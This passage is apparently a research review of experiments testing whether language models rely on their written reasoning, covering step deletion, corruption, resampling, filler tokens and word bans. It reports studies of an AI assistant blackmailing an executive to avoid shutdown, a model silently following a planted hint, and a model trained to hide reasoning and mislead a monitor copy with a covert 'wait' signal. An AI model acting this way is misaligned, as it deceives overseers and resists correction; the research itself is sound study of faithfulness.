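Steps 1 and 2 both contain 1,786, so if the experimenter deletes either one, the model can still read the number in the other. Step 3 only repeats the question. The model answers 1,527 after each deletion, so necessity is 0/3 and the score is zero. Now suppose the experimenter deletes steps 1 and 2 together, and the model gets the answer wrong because it has to multiply and subtract at once. The answer depended on having 1,786 somewhere in the text, even though each step that contains it scores zero.

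Similarly, an experimenter who had tested task switching only with plus and minus signs on the page might have concluded that inner speech does little to help people switch tasks.

Basu and Chakraborty reply that redundancy can't be the explanation. Suppose the text contains k independent routes to the answer, each enough by itself. Removing one step can break at most one route, so necessity is at most 1/k. GPT-5.4's necessity on film reviews was 0.1%, which they say would imply an absurd 1,000 or more routes to a verdict of "positive" or "negative".

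The algebra is backwards. If necessity is at most 1/k, a necessity of 0.001 means there are at most 1,000 routes. Two complete routes are enough to bring necessity to zero, because breaking one leaves the other, as with the pens. GPT-5.4 probably does judge film reviews without using its written reasoning, but a necessity of 0.1% doesn't establish that.

Padding also lowers necessity. If one sentence is crucial, necessity is 33% in a three-sentence reply and 8% in a twelve-sentence one. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote about twelve sentences in reply to each film review, so its necessity of 11% could mean that one sentence was typically crucial.

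Basu and Chakraborty's own experiment suggests that redundancy matters. They wrote 100 reviews with a single clue to the verdict and 100 with conflicting clues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. Conflicting clues raised necessity from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus, from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. When a review has only one clue, every sentence of reasoning about it makes the same point. When there are several, a sentence may be the only one that mentions its clue, so removing it can change a close verdict. Basu and Chakraborty instead take the increase to mean that conflict makes models reason. They also say that conflict consistently produced the highest necessity in these three models, but GPT-OSS-120B scored higher on two other tasks, with 35% on one that combined three features and 43% on chained sums.

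### Tests that allow for repetition

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, test each step under two conditions. In one, the earlier steps are intact. In the other, the experimenters have slightly changed the numbers in all the earlier steps. Under each condition they change the numbers in the step itself, force an answer straight after it, and measure how far the probability of the model's original answer moves:

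score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

In the pens example, step 2 may have little effect on the answer when step 1 is correct. But if step 1 says 1,796 instead, the answer depends heavily on whether step 2 has the right number, so step 2 gets credit.

On competition maths, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's still scored close to zero, with an average effect of half a percentage point or less. The score does seem to identify steps that models use. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's reasoning, the model kept most of its accuracy, but its accuracy fell quickly when they removed high-scoring steps. However, the scoring method forces an answer immediately, so a sentence such as "let me convert this to decimal first" scores low even if it leads to the solution.

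Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, deal with repetition by removing many steps together. They worked with five models of up to about 20 billion parameters:

1. They kept only maths problems that the model got right with reasoning and wrong at least four times out of five without it.
2. They deleted every sentence that stated the answer or was enough for it by itself.
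3. They cut the text off at the first point where the model could reliably answer.
4. They removed further sentences one after another, without putting any back, as long as the model still answered correctly at least four times out of five and the text remained reasonably natural for that model.

Between 18% and 31% of the shortened text remained. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, that is roughly 11 sentences out of an average of 87 on one set of problems. The model needs these sentences once the others are gone, though many would probably have seemed dispensable in the full text, where other sentences repeated their content.

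This is the best answer so far to the redundancy problem. It suggests that most sentences are dispensable but that the model still depends on the text. However, it applies only to texts that still led to the right answer after the second stage, in which Nikankin and colleagues deleted the sentences that gave the answer away. For the 14-billion-parameter distilled model, that was 1,022 of 3,014 texts on the larger set.

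### Corrupting a step

If a number is deleted, the model can work it out again, but it may follow a wrong number put in its place. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) changed one step, for instance from "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", and deleted all the steps after it. They then measured how much this weakened the model's preference for the right answer, using the raw scores a model gives every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. Their measure, the margin, is the right answer's score minus the highest-scoring wrong answer's, divided by the typical spread of that model's scores so that different models can be compared.

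loss = 100 × (margin with full text − margin with corrupted text) / |margin with full text|

A loss of 0 means the corruption had no effect, and a loss of 100 means it wiped out the model's preference for the right answer. A negative loss means the corruption strengthened that preference.

They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On school maths, the average loss was about 96% for DeepSeek-Coder, 97% for Llama and 61% for Gemma. On logic puzzles about invented creatures, it was 84% for DeepSeek-Coder, 21% for Llama and −52% for Gemma. Gemma got 99% of these puzzles right and became more confident in the right answer when its reasoning contained an error.

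Ye and colleagues call Gemma's text on these puzzles a post-hoc rationalization, but if the text had played no part, the loss would have been about 0. Something in the complete text must have lowered Gemma's confidence. The experimenters deleted the later steps as well as planting an error, so Gemma may have done better just because it had less text.

Their main finding is a "reasoning horizon" 70–85% of the way through the text, after which steps have little or negative influence. They define the horizon as the step where corruption does the most damage, so the damage is smaller after it by definition. Its position also varied more widely than that range. It was step 5 or 6 of 8 in maths, 9 to 11 of 12 in a task about matching brackets, and 11 to 16 of 16 in the logic puzzles. For Llama and DeepSeek-Coder, it was the last step of the logic puzzles, so there were no later steps where influence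 could fade.

A small drop in performance after a late error is also ambiguous, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, because the earlier steps may already have been enough to reach the answer. Lanham and colleagues, by contrast, let the model continue its reasoning after the mistake.

### Letting the model write the rest again

These experiments all test how a model responds to existing text. A step can also matter by changing what the model writes next. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured this effect for each sentence in a model's reasoning. They had the model continue its reasoning 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it. From the first batch, they kept only the runs in which the new sentence differed in meaning from the original. They then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the distributions of final answers in the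 two batches.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. The chance of a correct final answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal. It then got 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. Forcing an answer right after sentence 13 would miss that sentence's importance, because the model hadn't done the conversion yet.

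Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work generally had the largest effects on the answer. When Bogdan and colleagues made the model answer immediately instead of continuing to reason, sentences that calculated something had the largest effects. These results are compatible because the model needs the calculation for its answer, but once it has decided on a plan, it will usually write that calculation even if someone deletes the first attempt.

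The study used one 14-billion-parameter model and ten problems the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. A single sentence is most likely to change the result on such problems. No sentence could look important on a problem the model always solves.

A model may also put a deleted idea back a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the text. They used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant can blackmail the executive who is about to shut it down. Statements about wanting to survive were easy to keep out, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the models resorted to blackmail. Sentences in which the models made a plan had more influence.

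They also compared ways of adding a sentence that might discourage blackmail, such as one expressing doubt. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other texts had little effect. Sentences the model had produced at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. Experimenters' edits can therefore make written reasoning seem to affect the model's behavior less than it does.

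In another experiment, a prompt mentioned a professor's opinion, and the model followed it without saying so. Macar and colleagues then added the resulting reasoning, one sentence at a time, to a prompt that left out the opinion. The probability of the professor's answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Deleting one sentence at a time would have shown little effect, even though the text as a whole changed the answer.

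### Removing findings from a medical question

Afolabi and colleagues removed parts of exam questions, although they describe their experiment as removing reasoning steps. They had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer 100 medical exam questions in up to five steps and quote, for each step, the words in the question that it relied on. They then replaced the words quoted for one step with "[REDACTED]" in the question and had the model answer again from the beginning. This changed the answer for 10–12% of the steps.

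The experiment tests whether the answer depends on the findings that the model cites. That is a good test of honest reporting, but it can't show whether the model uses its written reasoning, because that reasoning wasn't available to it. The questions also repeat information. One describes a baby with "recurrent bacterial infections", and after the experimenters redacted those words, the next sentence still mentioned hospital stays for "his bacterial infections". Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one item at a time gives only a lower bound.

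They also say that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, but ChatGPT-5's accuracy fell from 92% to 90%. Removals spoiled 5% of its 92 right answers (about 4.6) and corrected 31% of its 8 wrong ones (about 2.5). Some of the corrections may be chance, because a model that is unsure can give a different answer when asked the same question again.

### Why the results are so far apart

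| Study | What the experimenters changed | How they got the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Basu and Chakraborty | Deleted one sentence of the reply | Asked again, with the question in view |
| Afolabi and colleagues | Redacted one finding in the question | Had the model reason afresh |
| Ye and colleagues | Corrupted one step and deleted the later ones | Measured the preference for the right answer |
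| Zhao and colleagues | Changed numbers in a step, with and without changes to earlier steps | Forced an answer straight after the step |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Removed many sentences together | Forced an answer from what was left |
| Bogdan and colleagues | Replaced one sentence | Let the model write the rest again |

The results disagree partly because the problems differ in how hard they are for the model. If a model can answer from the question alone, deleting a step will rarely change the answer, so a film review is a poor test for GPT-5.4. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* measured what share of its written reasoning a model can do without, cutting from the end. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, that share fell from 73% on the easiest competition problems to 46% on the hardest. For the larger QwQ-32B, it fell only from 95% to 85%, presumably because even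 the hardest problems were easier for it.

The share of steps that count also depends on the measure. Basu and Chakraborty count a step only if the answer changes, and found that 1.4% of Kimi-K2.5's steps were necessary in school maths. Zhao and colleagues count small shifts in probability, and about 65% of the steps of its successor, Kimi-K2.6, passed their threshold on harder problems. A step can easily raise the probability of an answer without being necessary for the model to give it.

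Basu and Chakraborty found 91% necessity in the distilled DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters, which neither difficulty nor repetition fully explains. School maths is easier than competition maths, which should lower necessity. Shorter texts could raise it somewhat because they leave less room for repetition. But in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, the 7-billion-parameter version needed only the first step of its reasoning to answer at least half of the school problems that it got right. If the larger version is at least as capable, it is hard to see how nearly every later step could be necessary. Unreadable answers would also produce a figure like 91%, so someone should check the raw replies for them before treating the figure as evidence of step-by-step reasoning.

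## Do the words themselves matter, or only the extra tokens?

Deleting or corrupting a step can't show whether the model needed the information in it or only the extra forward passes. Replacing the reasoning with filler tokens, such as a row of dots, helps separate these two explanations. This is the closest equivalent in model research to articulatory suppression, because the extra tokens remain but carry no information about the problem. But the dots don't occupy any part of the model in the way that repeating a word occupies a person's inner speech.

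Dots let a model do more calculation, but not a longer chain of steps that depend on one another. In the problem about pens, the model's layers can work on 47 × 38 while processing a dot, and the answer can draw on the result through the dot's stored activations. But the next token is another dot whatever the layers have computed, so the product never goes back into the first layer as input, as it does when the model writes "1,786". The model can spread the work across many dots, but each chain of steps has to fit within one pass through the layers. If a model does as well with dots as with its own words, it needed only the extra calculation that dots allow.

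### Small models had to learn to use dots

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small models on a puzzle that suits this kind of parallel work. The model gets a list of numbers and must decide whether any three add up to zero when it adds each digit position separately and keeps only the last digit of each sum. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three numbers do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. The model can use each dot to check whether one pair of numbers has a third that completes it, and no check depends on the result of another.

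On lists of 12 three-digit numbers, a model with 34 million parameters was correct every time when a row of dots came before its answer. Models that answered immediately got 66% right, which is close to guessing on this task, even though they had gone through their training data five times as often.

The models learned to use the dots only when half of their training examples spelled out the sum of every pair in a fixed order. Models trained on dots alone got about 71% right on slightly longer lists, no better than without dots. Worked examples in which each calculation depended on an earlier result didn't teach models to use dots either. People's written working is mostly of that kind, so Pfau and colleagues thought that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler. Lanham and colleagues also found no gain from dots in their 2023 tests.

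As long as the number of dots grows no faster than some power of the problem's length, any model of this design stays in the same highly parallel class as one that answers immediately. So if the usual conjecture holds, dots can't replace the written card orders in the rearrangement problem once the list of instructions is long enough.

### Frontier models gain without special training

Baherwani and colleagues gave 13 recent models three tasks: multiplying two four-digit numbers, doing five to seven nested arithmetic operations, and counting the variables in a piece of code. They tried 17 kinds of filler, including dots, the Fibonacci numbers, names of animals and the word "pause" over and over. The main comparison used the numbers from 1 to 100. The prompt contained ten solved examples, which had the same filler before their answers. Here are some of the results, in percent correct without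 and with filler:

| Model | Nested arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | 61.0 → 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

Baherwani and colleagues put the largest gains from filler at 13 points, which they describe as small compared with what written reasoning adds on the same problems. So some models can now use filler without being trained to, which the 2023 models apparently couldn't. But the extra tokens alone seem to account for only a minor part of the benefit of written reasoning on these tasks, and for some models none of it.

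Claude Opus 4.6 showed a much larger gain with filler on nested arithmetic, from 61.7% to 91.7%, but this figure is misleading. Experimenters can't write the opening of the model's reply to prevent reasoning, and it reasoned in words in about 90% of its attempts. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those attempts, which probably left them with the easier problems. In Opus 4.5, where they could try both methods, accuracy with filler was 67.4% when they discarded the attempts with reasoning and 57% to 58% when they prevented reasoning by writing the opening.

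The kind of filler matters more than one would expect if filler only supplied extra passes. The kinds that most harmed Qwen3-235B's multiplication when the prompt had no solved examples helped it most when the prompt had five or ten. Qwen3.5-397B's score fell from 90.6% to almost zero when the filler was animal names, because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote at great length, so the drop doesn't measure how much it can calculate. Psychologists face a similar problem when they choose a word for articulatory suppression, but the choice of filler can eliminate nearly all of a model's score. Testing only one kind of filler on one model could therefore be misleading.

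Reinforcement learning didn't make Qwen3-235B better at using filler either. The model came to strongly favor certain kinds of filler, but the advantage over answering without filler didn't persist at test time. Models may need to be trained on such tokens earlier, or with more guidance. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes training models to reason in special tokens that have no meaning in any human language, and cites earlier work in which models learned to benefit from a "pause" token.

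### What happens over the dots

A gain from filler doesn't show how the model uses it. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was a short chain of equations in which each value depends on the one before. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Another task was to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6). On this task, DeepSeek V3 gained only three percentage points.

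To see what the model was working on, the researchers applied its last step, which normally turns the top layer's output into a choice of token, to the activations at each dot. When the task was to add two recalled numbers, the first number tended to appear over the early dots and the second over later ones, and their sum appeared just before the answer. When the model got a sum wrong, both numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing, so it had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

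They then tested whether the answer depends on these activations. They paired questions that add the same number to different facts, such as two people's ages at death, and copied the activations over the dots from the first question into the second. In 500 pairs with 100 dots, the first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time.

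This is good evidence that the dots carry information about the particular question, but some of it may be information that the model would otherwise have read directly from the question. With dots in between, the answer draws less on the question and more on the dots: at one layer of DeepSeek V3, the share of attention going directly to the question fell from about 16% to 3–4%. Swapping the dots therefore also swaps some of the information the model uses about the question. The doubling of accuracy on the equations is better evidence that the model does extra computation at the dots.

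Brauer and colleagues also compared dots with written reasoning on the equations. With written reasoning, each intermediate value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values appeared across the layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. This is consistent with dots allowing more parallel computation within a single pass, and words allowing later passes to build on the results of earlier ones.

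Baherwani and colleagues studied Qwen3-235B's activations on a variable-counting task, where filler made of animal names helped a lot and filler made of Fibonacci numbers helped only a little. They ran the model with the Fibonacci numbers and replaced its activations over the filler, one layer at a time, with those from a run with animal names, a technique called patching. Patching any one of the first 30 or so of the model's 94 layers recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy between the two fillers. Patching layer 50 recovered about half, and patching any layer from 70 upwards recovered none.

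Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises in the early layers. Full recovery is expected at the lowest layers, however, because replacing the activations there is nearly the same as replacing the words. The decline in recovery at higher layers is more informative, since it suggests that by layer 70 the model has already extracted whatever it will use from the filler. Replacing the activations at a single position had no effect, so the useful part must be spread over the whole sequence.

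They also trained a probe to pick the right answer from the activations, where guessing would score 20%. It reached 70% over the animals at layer 75, compared with about 55% over the Fibonacci numbers and 56% without filler. The activations therefore held more information about the answer with the better filler, but this doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

One experiment doesn't fit the idea that filler helps by allowing extra calculation. On multiplication without solved examples, counting from 1 to 100 before answering raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When Baherwani and colleagues stopped the filler from drawing on anything before it, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. The model couldn't have been using the filler positions to multiply the numbers in the question. Perhaps the filler helps by putting distance between the question and the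 answer, or by changing how the model spreads its attention.

The gain in that experiment is small, and the baseline for what looks like the same test was about 42% in another set of runs. But the probability of the right answer rose by almost exactly the same amount with and without the block, so the result probably isn't noise. It doesn't conflict with the findings on DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, since filler may help different models in different ways. For Claude Opus 4.5, repeating "pause" after a multiplication problem added nine points, while repeating it before the problem added less than two. This difference doesn't show whether filler helps by processing the question or by separating it from the answer, because filler that comes first can do neither.

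The filler control therefore measures more than the effect of extra computation. When filler helps, some of the gain may come from changes in position and attention, which real reasoning also causes.

### Learning from the wrong reasoning

*Beyond Semantics* describes maze experiments on models with about 380 million parameters, trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned from search records swapped between mazes, which kept the form of the reasoning but removed its connection to the problem. Another group trained without records and learned to give only the path.

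On new mazes of the main kind, models trained on correct records found a valid path 80% of the time, compared with 83% for those trained on swapped records and 10% for those trained on paths alone. Separate models were trained on a more open, cave-like kind of maze, where those trained on swapped records succeeded 89% of the time and those trained on correct records 56%. Reinforcement learning on correct paths then raised the correct-record models' success rate to 89%, but the share of their correct paths that followed a valid search record fell from 81% to 43%.

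These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the models find a path by carrying out the search in writing, but they don't show what the irrelevant records do. The records may work as filler, giving the model thousands of extra positions. Or they may help only during training. Each record describes how someone would explore a maze, so predicting its thousands of tokens could teach a model more about mazes than predicting a short path. An experimenter could test this by making a model trained on swapped records give its path immediately. If it still did well, it needed the records only for learning, just as GPT-2 Small needed the steps of long multiplication only for learning.

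These results refute the general argument that if a model improves when it learns to write intermediate text, it must be using the meaning of that text. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, and report largely consistent results. But in all these experiments someone chose the text and trained the model to reproduce it. In the swapped condition, a model that relied on the records would have done badly, so training pushed it to ignore them. A frontier model, by contrast, learns from text in which the steps usually do bear on the answer, and its reinforcement learning favours whatever steps help. When experiments corrupt a number in the middle of a calculation, such models often go on to use the corrupted number.

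### Banning "wait" and "alternatively"

Experimenters can also forbid certain words instead of replacing the whole text. Reasoning models often write "wait", "hmm" or "alternatively" when they seem to reconsider. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, banned about 35 such words in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In one condition they asked the model to avoid the words, and in the other they set each word's probability to zero. The table gives the percentage of correct first answers for the second method and for a control that banned randomly chosen words.

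| Questions (7-billion-parameter model) | No ban | Markers banned | Random words banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language) | 63.7 | 66.0 | 61.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 38.7 | 41.5 | 39.0 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 21.6 | 23.4 | 20.1 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 91.2 | 89.5 | 88.8 |

Without the markers, the smaller model's maths scores (1.5 billion parameters) fell from 15.1% to 10.1% on the competition problems and from 78.6% to 75.6% on the school ones. There are only 30 competition problems, so a difference of two percentage points is less than one problem.

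The control is good, and it suggests that "wait" and similar markers are no more necessary than other words. But some of the improvement may come from the token limit. Yu and colleagues cut every reply off at 4,096 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model on hard problems. If banning the markers shortens the text, more replies will reach an answer before the limit.

After the ban, the models kept checking their work using different words, much as someone who may not say "minus" can still say "take away". The experiment therefore shows that a model can do without the word "wait", but not whether it can do without the checking. This also partly answers the dispute about "aha", because if a model changes its approach equally well without such a word, the word was at most one of several ways to mark the change.

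Other small words may matter more. *CALM* (2026) tests banning individual words to shorten reasoning. Banning "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm" together maintained accuracy, but banning connectives that steer the argument lowered it. A possible explanation is that a connective limits what kind of text can plausibly follow, which "hmm" hardly does.

### A few pivotal tokens against many random ones

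Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, used the size of the model's activations to look for important tokens. The activations at each position form a long list of numbers, and the list's size, or norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. In the last quarter of the layers, the tokens with the largest norms were often words such as "if", "so", "but" and "then". The researchers shrank these tokens' activations to a tenth of their size while the model wrote, and compared this with shrinking the same share of randomly chosen activations.

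In their worked example, three friends share some money. Alice gets a third, Bob gets a quarter of what remains, and Carol gets the last $60. When they suppressed 271 random tokens out of 2,048, the text filled with stray Chinese characters and broken words, but the model still set up the equation and reached the right total of $120. When they suppressed only 91 tokens with large norms, the model restated part of the problem and then produced repeated symbols.

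The larger tests showed the same pattern, though less dramatically. Qwen3-14B normally got 96% of GSM8K problems right. When the researchers suppressed about 5% of tokens in each of the chosen layers, its accuracy fell to 34% if they picked the tokens with the largest norms and to 61% if they picked at random. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 88% to 80% with the largest norms and to 86% with random picks.

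Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's reasoning is concentrated in a few pivotal tokens. The comparison is biased toward that conclusion, because cutting a large set of activations by 90% removes more than cutting a small set by 90%. A fairer control would disturb random tokens by the same absolute amount. The suppression also changes activations rather than deleting words, so it can damage the model's ability to write at all, and the repeated symbols look like that kind of damage. In the random condition, much of the wording was garbage, but the quantities and the answer survived. Paraphrasing the text also did little harm in 2023. Both findings suggest that exact wording matters less than the results the text contains.

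### Long text with worse answers

If extra tokens were all that mattered, a model should do about as well whenever it writes at length. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, tested something close to this. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that are more active when a prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning than when it asks for a direct answer. They then suppressed 25 of these features in Qwen3-4B while it reasoned step by step:

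| Questions | Correct | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 61.1% → 12.1% | 421 → 479 |
| Putting three objects in order | 98.8% → 62.8% | 458 → 401 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.8% → 21.7% | 510 → 476 |

He and colleagues conclude that writing at length isn't enough for reliable reasoning. A length limit may have exaggerated the school maths result, which looks like the strongest evidence. The ordinary replies on GPQA averaged 510 tokens and varied by only about 12, which suggests they were cut off at 512. Many of them probably never reached an answer, which would explain why the model did worse than the 25% it could get by guessing. The same limit seems to apply to school maths, where suppression made replies longer on average, so some of the fall to 12% may come from unfinished work.

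The ordering puzzles are better evidence because they don't seem to have the same limit, since the replies varied widely in length. Accuracy fell by 36 points even though the model still wrote about 400 tokens in the usual place, so those tokens alone were not enough to maintain it.

It is less clear that the words were at fault. Suppressing features can harm the model's calculation inside each pass as well as the text it writes. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, suppressed the three most active features in a 7-billion-parameter distilled model and found that its mathematical formatting got worse each time. Suppressing one of them also made the model write longer and more repetitive text. That looks like broader damage than a loss of reasoning. One could test this by giving the text from a suppressed run to an undamaged copy of the model and forcing it to answer.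 If that copy also got the puzzles wrong, the harm would lie in the words.

### Length, position and meaning

He and colleagues also did the reverse experiment, which gives better evidence about the effect of length. They asked for a direct answer and strengthened a single feature at the first token of the reply. Llama-3.3-70B then wrote 53 tokens on average instead of 12, and its accuracy on school maths rose from 46.7% to 88.8%. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, it wrote 268 tokens and got 96.1% right. The shorter reasoning therefore achieved about 85% of the improvement with a fifth of the text. Hundreds of extra forward passes can't have been the main source of the benefit here, since a short calculation did nearly as well.

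Having some text in a particular position can matter, separately from the text's length or meaning. In another of their experiments, Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B to answer two maths questions in one reply. They rewarded right answers to the second question and penalized any reasoning about it in the text for the first. The model learned to write filler text in the first slot. Deleting that text lowered its accuracy on the second question from 96.5% to 94.4%, and putting one random token in the slot restored it. The content made no difference, but the model had learned to rely on something being there. Deleting text can therefore cause a small drop in accuracy just by leaving a gap, which is a reason to fill the gap before measuring the drop.

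A word's effect on a model can have little to do with its ordinary meaning. Baherwani and colleagues also rewarded the model for reaching right answers through text that would mislead an untrained copy of itself. It learned to state the right answer early, write a word such as "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong answer. The untrained copy followed the argument. A reader would take "wait" as a sign of second thoughts, but the trained model used it as a signal to disregard the argument that followed and return to its first answer.

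No experiment here has separated length, position and meaning in one frontier model on one set of problems. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try ordinary reasoning text as filler. An experimenter could replace a model's reasoning on one problem with reasoning it wrote for another, cut to the same length, and then force an answer. If the model did no better than with dots, it would need words about the problem it was solving. If it did nearly as well as with its original reasoning, the maze results would apply to frontier models.
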